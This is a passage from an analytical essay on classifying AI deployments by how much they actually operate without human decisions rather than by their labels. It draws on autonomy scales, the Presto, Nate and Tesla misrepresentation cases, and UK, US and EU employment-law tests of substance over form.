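# Classifying AI deployments by how they operate, not by how they are labelled

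## What autonomy tiers are and what depends on them

An autonomy tier is a step on a scale that ranks AI systems by how much they do without a person deciding. Such scales predate today's AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that companies build for their own use, traces them to the ten levels that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known modern version is the set of driving automation levels from SAE, the engineering society, which runs from a human driver doing everything (Level 0) to a car that needs no driver (Level 5). Since 2025, researchers and companies have been writing similar scales for AI agents, which are systems that produce text and also use software tools to take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file. Lawmakers and companies can attach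 duties to each tier, so that systems with more autonomy must have more safeguards.

The hard part is deciding which step a system is on. Suppose a bank adopts the kind of loan agent that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent pulls the applicant's credit record, verifies income, fills in the application, and pauses for a person's approval before it writes anything to the bank's systems. The bank's AI policy reads "staff approve every action". The staff have seen hundreds of these prompts and found nearly all of them fine, so they click "approve" within a second or two and read very few. The policy is still accurate, because staff do click "approve" before every change.

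A *deployment* is an AI system in use for a particular task, together with its settings, its permissions and the people around it. The *label* is what an organisation says about a deployment's autonomy in a policy, contract, marketing or filing. *Observed operation* is what the system and its reviewers actually do, as far as an investigator could establish from records, tests and witnesses.

The clicking is plausible. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions,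 and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Classifying Claude Code by its default settings would therefore misrepresent a large part of its use. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so some of those who had stopped approving actions were probably still watching. These figures come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, so loan clerks may behave differently.

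### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well a system performs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scale on this distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a choice developers make. A very capable agent runs at low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended if the task is simple enough. Their example of the latter is an agent that does calculations in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool.

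*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at ExxonMobil that gives each system two grades, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). Reviewers grade capability first, which sets a ceiling on the allowed level. They then lower that level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person invokes every task, the system needs a redesign.

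Both deployments that Zheng and colleagues present run at a lower tier than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4, open-ended work without step-by-step supervision, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company limits it to A2, advice only, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

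Some evidence suggests the same gap exists at a larger scale. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic found that the rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had driven the rise, each new model should have produced a jump. But the product and its user base were also changing over those months, so the trend cannot show how much of the rise came from people choosing to let Claude work longer without interruption.

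*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, separates autonomy from capability less sharply. It defines autonomy as an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues also blur the distinction when they propose a way to measure autonomy. They would give an agent a set of tasks, first with no help and then with increasing amounts of help, and assign it the level at which it first passes. This seems to test how much help the agent needs, whereas a regulator would want to know how much it gets. An agent that passed every task alone would be assigned the top level, even if every deployment of it had an approval step.

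The word "designed" in their definition causes a different problem. The bank's agent has an approval step in its design, no matter how little attention the staff pay to it. For assigning duties, it is better to define autonomy as how far a deployment acts without a person deciding, because that definition allows practice to differ from design.

### Two scales

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five levels with one agent that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, model and tools are the same at every level.

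| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over any step. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking the user which literature to pursue. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
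| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only for things like a password or a yes to the report's format. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch. |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels, starting from the tasks the system performs. They call the person or group directing the system the "principal". At A.0, the system can act only as the principal dictates, and at A.1 it handles a single automated task. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at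 A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo self-driving car at A.4.

If the bank's loan agent operates as the policy describes, it fits A.3 well on the task scale, because it does most of the work and needs a person for the important decisions. On the user-role scale it looks like L4. The clerk doesn't plan, doesn't share the work and isn't there to contribute expertise, which leaves only the role of approver. A rule whose duties began at "level 4" would therefore apply to this deployment under the user-role scale but not under the task scale.

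Converting between the scales doesn't obviously help. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, treat A.3 as corresponding to L2. They needed only a minimum level for entry, and the match may be good enough for that. As a general conversion, it would place the loan agent two levels below the one that fits its clerk's actual role.

The bank's policy that "staff approve every action" doesn't identify the tier either. Feng and colleagues include approval before actions in the controls an L1 agent must have, and approval of consequential actions in those for L4, so the policy could describe a deployment near the bottom of the scale or near the top. To tell which, we need to know who makes the plan and what the person adds to it.

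### In the loop and on the loop

Policies often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" instead of using numbered levels. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two phrases by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person can step in to prevent or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

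A system that requires approval (a gate) cannot act until someone agrees, whereas one with a veto window (a switch) goes ahead unless someone stops it. One older automation scale places these at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as if they differed only in how automated they are, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind.

The answer also depends on the decision in question. In Baum and Laux's example of a car, the driver must confirm lane changes (in the loop), while the car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast to confirm or override, so a person can only set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a third, anticipatory way of being on the loop. Likewise, the bank's clerk is in the loop for changes to the bank's records but has no part in how the agent weighs an applicant's payslips.

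This definition depends on a person's position in the process, not on how much attention they pay. Baum and Laux say explicitly that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. Suppose the bank rewrote the software so that changes went through after a minute unless the clerk objected. The structure would change, because the clerk could still block a change but would no longer have to approve it. If the clerk had been approving everything anyway, though, the loans would come out much the same.

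### What a tier decides

Tiers are most often used to set safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. The *TrustX* scheme adopts the five user roles and calls for more rigorous controls as the level rises. At ExxonMobil, the tier helps determine whether a project is approved and who is accountable for its failures. AI companies' safety policies also use autonomy thresholds, and UK data protection law uses a related test of whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision.

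Legal liability is the most serious consequence anyone has proposed attaching to an autonomy tier. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, models its proposal on British law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility passes to the company behind the technology. The brief applies this idea to AI agents on a five-level scale. Liability stays largely with the user at levels 1 and 2 and begins to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4. At level 5 it falls more heavily on the developer and might become strict, meaning the developer would pay for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness.

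The brief acknowledges that self-driving cars under the Act were not yet on British roads when it came out, so there was little evidence that the arrangement worked. It also notes that the Act requires a car to have official authorisation before it drives itself, and that there is no equivalent for AI agents. Finally, a user who expects the developer to pay might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly, so Interface wants both the user and the developer to bear some liability.

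Disclosure is the other main requirement that could depend on the tier. Interface suggests logging what an agent decided and when it handed over to a person, notifying people when an agent rather than a human did a task, and requiring registration and formal audits for the more autonomous systems.

The label an organisation prefers depends on which of these is at stake. If higher tiers require more safeguards, the bank benefits from a low one. But if a customer sues over a bad loan and greater autonomy shifts liability to the developer, the bank benefits from a high tier, while the developer will argue that the clerks were in charge. So an inspector can't assume that labelling errors all run in the same direction.

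### Who assigns the tier

Organisations usually assign autonomy levels to their own agents. ExxonMobil's process relies on risk questionnaires and trained internal advisers, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work how much the advisers' judgments of the level vary. Staufer and colleagues, working as outsiders, assigned levels to the 30 agents they studied using public documents and, where they could get access, product demos. They did not test how the agents behaved. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments on the drafts. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's maximum level.

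Hsu and colleagues go furthest in tying the tier to evidence. Their working draft for financial firms has tiers from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action, and a deployment qualifies only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows consistent reflexive acceptance, the deployment is T3, whatever the software settings are. The definition includes no minimum review time. They also grade the evidence by whether the firm compiled a profile from its own documents and settings without running anything, the firm tested the deployment itself, or an independent assessor ran the tests.

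That choice determines the bank's tier. Its policy and software settings support T2, but its approval log, which shows a click every second or two and almost no rejections, supports T3. So before any duty can depend on the tier, someone has to decide who assigns it and on what evidence.

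## How a label and a system's operation come apart

An organisation that grades its own systems may have reasons to grade them too low or too high. A low tier saves money if duties rise with autonomy. In California, for instance, a carmaker needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it puts cars with features at SAE Level 3 or above on public roads, but not for Level 2, where the driver has to keep watching. A high tier can bring in money because investors and customers usually pay more for a product that replaces staff than for one that staff have to run.

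Tesla has had reason to use a lower label with its regulator and a higher one with the public. In March 2021, its staff told the California DMV on a call that the company was "firmly in L2", according to notes released after a public records request (California DMV, 2021). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was meanwhile telling the public to expect Level 5, a car that needs no driver, by the end of the year. When the DMV asked about this, one of the Tesla staff on the call said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". The lower label was accurate at the time, so Tesla wasn't understating anything to the DMV, which issues permits, but potential buyers were hearing a higher label.

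The three documented cases below are all overstatements of automation, but they are only weak evidence that overstatement is more common than understatement. Investors who lose money on a false claim of automation have a reason to complain and laws to sue under. If a bank promises human review but lets a machine reject a loan application, the applicant will probably never find out that no person reviewed it.

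### Routes to a wrong label

A label can be wrong even if nobody lied. The clerks at the imaginary bank click "approve" without reading. This is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. A recruiter who confirms every rejection from a screening tool does the same. An inspector who only reads documents will miss the problem. A high approval rate doesn't prove that clerks are rubber-stamping, because an attentive clerk would also approve nearly everything from an agent that was nearly always right. The inspector therefore needs to know what the clerks do with bad proposals.

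Permissions can also widen after someone writes the label. After a few months without problems, the bank might let the agent update addresses without asking, then correct income figures, then issue loans under £1,000. Each change is a small settings request, and none obviously requires a new policy. Users of coding agents often loosen permissions in the same way.

A software update can have a similar effect even if nobody changes the permissions. California's DMV first concluded that the beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving fell outside its rules for autonomous vehicles. In January 2022, the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. Its reasons included recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal safety investigations. These all concerned what the cars were doing on the road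 and didn't depend on Tesla changing its description of the product.

An advisory tool can end up making the decisions without any change to its software. Suppose a bank buys a credit score as one input among several, and in the first month loan officers often depart from it. A manager then requires a written justification whenever an officer disagrees with the score. Disagreeing now takes ten minutes longer than agreeing, so officers with a queue of applicants do it less often. A year later they depart from the score in one case out of 200. Some of that fall might come from officers learning that the score is better than they are, but the decision has still moved from them to the tool. The supplier's manual still describes the product as decision support, and its settings have not changed since the first day.

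Classifying the parts of a workflow separately can also produce a label that doesn't match how the whole system operates. Suppose the bank replaces its loan agent with three tools. One extracts income from payslips, one calculates a score, and one sends a refusal to every applicant below a cut-off. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's task scale, each tool is classified as A.1, a single automated task, but together they refuse loans without any person taking part. The split alone doesn't prove evasion, since the bank may have made it because small parts are easier to test. But a rule still has to define what counts as one system. If that includes everything the bank uses to decide a loan application, splitting the software doesn't change the tier.

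Suppose instead that the policy requires approval for every payment without naming who gives it, and the bank assigns the job to a second AI model. This doesn't make the deployment any less autonomous, because the approver is not a person, though the second model may be a good safeguard, perhaps a better one than a tired clerk. Mixed arrangements are harder to describe fairly. If the second model approves 9,800 payments out of 10,000 and sends the other 200 to a clerk, the bank could advertise "AI with human review" even though the clerk reviews only 2% of the payments.

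Each of these routes leaves the bank's system with more autonomy than its label suggests. Hidden human labour has the opposite effect, because people do work that customers and investors believe software does. Two American companies, Presto Automation and Nate, are the best-documented examples.

### Presto Automation

Presto sold restaurants a product called Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it filed five registration statements, which companies must file before offering securities to the public. In them, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. In January 2023, it also told investors that Presto Voice had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

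The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that the first version of Presto's own technology could not complete a single order without human help (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). It converted the customer's speech to text and displayed the text to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers typed the order into the ordering system, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. This version operated at roughly A.1 on the task scale, although Presto sold the product as needing no human help. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

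Presto's 95% figure counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that a worker overseas had typed in from start to finish was recorded as having no intervention. The rate could be 95% even if people handled every order. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that, even on this narrow count, restaurants using its own technology averaged 85%. If a regulator asked companies to report an intervention rate without defining "intervention", they could mislead it in the same way.

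Much of the evidence that Presto's system was less automated than its label implied comes from the company's internal messages. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that the system ran unsupervised when it did not. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was quoting investors a figure above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Outsiders had much less evidence. An analyst who covered the company's shares learned how much of the work people did only when Presto disclosed it in November 2023.

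Presto started correcting its claims after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders. In November it said these workers were involved in over 70% of orders. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that workers were involved in 100% of orders at most of the others.

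Presto settled the case in January 2025. Without admitting or denying the findings, it agreed to an order to stop violating securities law. The order contains no fine, and the SEC took into account the company's finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. Presto Automation (2025) announced a sale of its assets in January 2025, and the business carried on as a private company with $18 million of new capital.

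### Nate

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced securities fraud and wire fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He has pleaded not guilty, so the details of how the app worked are allegations.

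Saniger told investors that Nate could transact "without human intervention", apart from occasional edge cases the AI failed to complete. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the purchases by hand. In autumn 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger allegedly had engineers build simple bots to help the contractors, although he had told investors that Nate didn't use bots.

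The company had an internal dashboard that accurately showed its automation rate throughout. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling it a trade secret. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds the allegation that Nate prioritised investors' orders so that they would appear seamless. If so, an investor who tried the app before investing would have tested a better service than ordinary customers got. The same could happen to any inspector the company recognises.

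According to Fortune (2025), the technology news site The Information first exposed Nate's use of human labour in 2022. Nate then failed to complete a funding round and closed in January 2023 (The D&O Diary, 2025). Saniger had raised more than $40 million, and investors lost tens of millions.

In June 2026, more than a year after the charges, the criminal case and a parallel SEC lawsuit were both still at an early stage. The criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial rather than settlement. Presto settled without admitting anything, so a contested trial would better test how far liability for such claims extends.

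### Tesla

California's case against Tesla concerned the words the company used to sell its cars. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still could not in December 2025.

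Tesla's own account of its engineering supports the DMV on this point. In the 2021 call, its staff estimated that moving to a higher level would require roughly one or two million miles of driving per driver intervention. The 824 cars in the city-streets pilot, 753 of them driven by employees, had covered about 153,000 miles in total. Even if no driver had intervened, that would have been too few miles to demonstrate the required rate. At the July 2025 hearing, the DMV's evidence was mostly about the marketing. WardsAuto lists examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media, along with user complaints.

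The administrative law judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla avoided the suspension because it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February.

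Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. It argues that the DMV presented no evidence that any California consumer was actually confused, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, quotes Tesla's claim that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. These are serious arguments about advertising, but they don't affect the car's automation level, because Tesla and the DMV agree that a driver has to supervise it.

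The name could still affect how the cars operate. The DMV argued that Tesla's messaging led drivers to rely on the technology too much. If that is right, a driver who believes the name watches the road less, and the car runs with less supervision than Level 2 assumes. This is dangerous, and it brings the car's operation closer to what the overstated name implies.

Tesla has since changed the name in Europe too, to "Tesla Assisted Driving", after German objections (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). It does not yet offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars. It aims to do so in the second quarter of 2027, but only in limited areas and only for cars that owners add to Tesla's own taxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

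### Deceit, error and drift

A label can misdescribe how a system operates for three reasons. In *deceit*, the organisation knows how its system operates and describes it differently. In *error*, the organisation believes the label but has misunderstood the system or never checked. In *drift*, the label was right when someone wrote it, but the system's operation has since changed.

If the allegations are true, the Nate case is one of deceit. The Presto case is more mixed. Presto's executives knew how much its own technology relied on people. But before September 2022, every unit it had installed used another company's technology, and Presto already claimed that these units eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for this claim because it lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help the supplier used. Its executives knew that people supported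 the supplier's system to some extent, so the claim was careless at best. Presto also had no established process for reviewing its regular filings, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Under those conditions, a company can publish a false label without anyone there deliberately choosing it.

Tesla's intent is harder to determine. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge's view that the name followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". But "Full Self-Driving Capability" was also partly a forecast, and Tesla's staff told the DMV in 2021 that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that millions of cars from 2019 to early 2023 lack the hardware to drive unsupervised. Buyers would have received the same car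 whether or not Tesla believed the forecast.

The imaginary bank is a case of drift. Nobody there lied, and its policy may have fairly described the first month. But drift can turn into deceit if a manager sees a log with an approval every second or two and still tells customers that staff consider each loan.

A test for classifying deployments doesn't need to establish why a label doesn't match how a system operates. Safeguards exist because of what a system does to people, and an applicant whose case nobody considered is in the same position whether the bank lied, made a mistake or became lax. Proving intent is also slow. It took internal messages to show what Presto's executives knew, and Saniger's case was still in its early stages four years after journalists first raised doubts about Nate. If a deployment kept its old tier until someone proved bad faith, it could run for years without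 the right safeguards.

Requiring knowledge would also reward organisations for not finding out how their systems operate. A bank that never looked at its approval log could keep its low tier, while a more careful bank that looked would lose it.

Classifying a system by how it operates also doesn't require proof that its label misled people. In October 2026 a US appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports, there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. Such proof matters when buyers seek money together for having been deceived, but it isn't needed to determine whether a car needs a driver.

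Penalties are different because they punish past conduct as well as correcting the classification. US securities law already bases them partly on state of mind. Violating the anti-fraud provision cited in the Presto order requires only negligence, but the criminal charges against Saniger require proof that he meant to defraud, and each carries up to 20 years in prison. Punishing drift as harshly as deceit would be unfair and would discourage organisations from reporting what they find in their own logs.

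An honest organisation could object that a higher tier is costly and feels like a punishment even without a fine. The DMV's handling of Tesla suggests a partial answer. The DMV made its finding straight away but gave the company 60 days to fix the label before any suspension began. A bank would need a similar chance to restore real review or accept the higher tier, though there is a good case for a shorter period because loans go out every day.

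## How employment law looks past the contract

Courts have dealt with mislabelled employment for decades. A company that calls the people who work for it self-employed usually avoids paying them the minimum wage or holiday pay, so it has a reason to use the label even for people who work much as employees do. Lawyers say a court is putting *substance over form* when it classifies an arrangement by how it works in practice, whatever the documents call it.

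UK law divides people who work into three groups. Employees have the most rights, including protection from unfair dismissal, while people who run their own businesses have few. A middle group is self-employed but works personally within someone else's business. The law calls both employees and this middle group "workers", and all workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid leave.

### The car valeters

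In the UK Supreme Court's *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011), 20 people who cleaned cars at an auction site in Derbyshire claimed the minimum wage and holiday pay. Their contracts seemed to rule this out. Each cleaner had signed a statement that he was a self-employed contractor. In 2007 Autoclenz, which paid them, added two clauses. One let the cleaners send someone else to do the work. Under the other, they didn't have to turn up and the company didn't have to offer them any work. An employee must do the work in person, and employer and employee must have obligations to each other, so either clause, if genuine, would have defeated a claim to be an employee.

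In practice, Autoclenz set the rates of pay and changed them without asking the valeters. It supplied the equipment and prepared the valeters' invoices for them. One valeter, Paul Huntington, had worked elsewhere only once in 17 years. The company's own site manager confirmed that he relied on the valeters to turn up. They had to tell him in advance if they couldn't.

In ordinary contract law, a signature binds the person who signs, even if they never read the document, and the tribunal judge strongly suspected that Huntington hadn't. A court can disregard a sham contract, but traditionally only if everyone who signed it meant it to mislead. The UK Supreme Court thought this too narrow for employment, where a company can usually write the terms and the other person has to accept them or lose the work. An earlier judge had warned that "armies of lawyers" would otherwise put substitution clauses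 into contracts as a matter of form. The court asked what the two sides had really agreed, and treated the document as one piece of evidence. It found that the valeters were employees, without requiring proof that Autoclenz meant to deceive anyone.

A right can be genuine even if nobody has ever used it, so the test isn't simply a count of what people did. If Autoclenz had really been willing to accept substitutes, the clause would have counted even if every valeter had always turned up in person. The clause failed because nobody seriously expected a valeter to use it. This is the hardest part of the comparison with AI, because a bank clerk who could reject a loan but never does also has an unused right.

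Looking at how people work in practice doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In 2004 the Inland Revenue, then the tax authority, reviewed how Autoclenz engaged its valeters and leaned towards classifying them as self-employed.

### Uber's drivers

Uber's contracts were more elaborate. Under them, a Dutch Uber company supplied drivers with software and collected their fares, a London company acted as their booking agent, and each ride was a contract between the driver and the passenger. Uber argued that, under the valeters' case, a court could set aside written terms only if practice contradicted them, and that its own practice didn't. A dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal agreed. The argument is serious because the same facts often fit two descriptions. For example, a driver who picks up a passenger through an app could be serving his own customer or Uber's.

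In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that Uber's written contracts determined whether its drivers were workers. The right to the minimum wage comes from an Act of Parliament, not from a contract, so the judges had to decide whom Parliament meant to protect. They concluded that it meant to protect people who depend on a company that controls their work. Such a company can usually dictate the contract too, so starting from the contract's wording would let Uber decide whether the law applied to it. The legislation also cancels any term that tries to take workers' rights away. The judges held that this includes terms that do so indirectly, by describing the relationship in a way that leaves the driver with no claim. The rest of a contract can still serve as evidence.

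They then looked at control, relying on five findings by the employment tribunal that heard the case in 2016. The most important was that Uber set the fares. Drivers could charge less than the app calculated but not more, and any discount came out of their own pay. Uber also dictated the contract terms for its drivers and for the service they gave passengers.

Drivers could turn down rides, but Uber limited that choice. The app gave a driver ten seconds to respond and didn't reveal the destination until he had picked up the passenger. A driver who accepted fewer than 80% of requests got warnings. If he didn't improve, the app logged him off for ten minutes after he declined three in a row, which an internal Uber document called a "penalty".

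Uber also controlled how drivers did the job. It vetted their cars, and drivers who left the route suggested by the app did so at their own financial risk. Once a driver had done 200 trips, an average rating below 4.4 out of 5 led to a series of interventions, and Uber removed the driver from the app if the rating stayed that low. Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers. It channelled their messages, handled complaints and forbade drivers to contact passengers after a ride except to return lost property. It generated an invoice from the driver to the passenger that the passenger never received.

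Drivers were free to choose when and where to work, and to drive for Uber's competitors. The judges accepted this but held that it didn't change the drivers' status while they were working. Uber's explanation for its controls, that refusals delayed passengers, didn't help it either. The judges didn't doubt the explanation, but a good commercial reason for controlling someone doesn't weaken the control.

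They also compared Uber with hotel booking sites, which use standard contracts, collect payments and take a fee in much the same way. The hotels set their own prices and decide what sort of rooms to offer, and guests use the ratings to choose between them. Uber's passengers couldn't choose a driver, and Uber used the ratings to decide which drivers to remove. So a star rating can be a sign of independence or of control, depending on what the company does with it.

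### Who has to prove it

The drivers finally won more than four years after the tribunal first ruled in their favour. Weighing all the facts takes a long time, and the company usually holds most of the records. A *rebuttable presumption* helps with both problems by applying one classification by default until the organisation proves that another is correct.

Suppose a courier says she is an employee, and neither she nor the company can show who decided her routes. The missing evidence counts against her if she has to prove her case, but against the company if the law presumes she is an employee. The presumption gives the company a reason to keep records and produce them. UK minimum wage law contains such a presumption, although the judges in Uber's case didn't need to rely on it.

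California has a particularly strict version, the ABC test. The state's Supreme Court adopted it in *Dynamex Operations West v Superior Court* (2018), a case about delivery drivers, and the legislature extended it in a law known as Assembly Bill 5, which took effect in 2020. A person who works for pay counts as an employee unless the hirer proves all three of these things:

- A: the person is free from the hirer's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
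- B: the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- C: the person customarily runs an independent business in the same line of work.

A hirer that fails any one of the conditions loses. Condition B would have settled the valeters' case almost immediately, because a company that sells car cleaning can't argue that cleaning cars is outside its business. The courts would not have needed to decide whether the substitution clause was genuine.

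But under B, people who really are independent also count as employees, such as a freelance translator who takes a single job from a translation agency. California's legislature eventually exempted a long list of occupations. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 22, a measure backed by Uber and other app companies. It treats app-based drivers, the workers the strict test was best known for covering, as contractors instead if the companies meet certain conditions. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

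The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a little more from the worker. Under Article 4, a person's status depends mainly on how the work is actually done, including how the platform uses automated systems to organise it, whatever the contract calls it. Article 5 presumes employment when facts indicate direction and control, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. What counts as control depends partly on national law, so two couriers who do the same job in different countries could be classified differently.

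Under Article 5, workers' representatives can also start a case where national law allows it, and an authority that suspects misclassification must act on its own initiative. But the presumption doesn't apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it.

A platform might try to avoid an employer's obligations by putting another company between itself and the courier. Article 3 requires countries to give people who work through an intermediary the same protection as those the platform engages directly. This may not be enough in practice. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) treats subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and supports a ban on it. A bank that uses AI could similarly hire an outside firm to supply its reviewers, and then say that it does not know how carefully they read.

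Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that only four did so. Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft the day before the deadline. They cite official figures of about 43 million platform workers in the EU, one in five of them misclassified. It is too early to know whether the presumption will reduce that share.

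In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a global treaty on platform work, Convention 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and the UK abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Article 9 requires countries to ensure that platform workers are correctly classified, "guided mainly by the facts relating to the performance of work". It doesn't require a presumption, but Vogt, of the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation, argues that a country with widespread misclassification would struggle to comply without one or something equally effective. A government could fairly reply that the negotiators could have included a presumption and didn't. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, notes that the convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

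The convention also reduces what a company gains from a false label, because many of its protections, including workplace safety and the right to join a union, apply to every platform worker regardless of employment status. The main exception is the guarantee of minimum pay and expenses, which covers only employees. Rules for AI could likewise apply some basic duties, such as keeping logs, to every deployment regardless of tier.

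### Rights that nobody uses

A court can examine practice closely and still decide for the company. In November 2016 a union asked Deliveroo to negotiate with it on behalf of food couriers in Camden and Kentish Town, London, and Deliveroo refused. In May 2017, shortly before the first hearing and after Uber's drivers had won their tribunal case, Deliveroo gave the couriers a new contract that let them send a substitute without asking the company first.

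The union lost at every stage. The final appeal, the UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), was about trade union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which depend on an employment relationship. The judges held that the riders' broad right to send a substitute was, on its face, totally inconsistent with such a relationship. They also accepted that the right was real. Deliveroo didn't police it or punish riders for using it. The company also let riders work for its competitors and didn't end the contracts of those who turned down too many orders.

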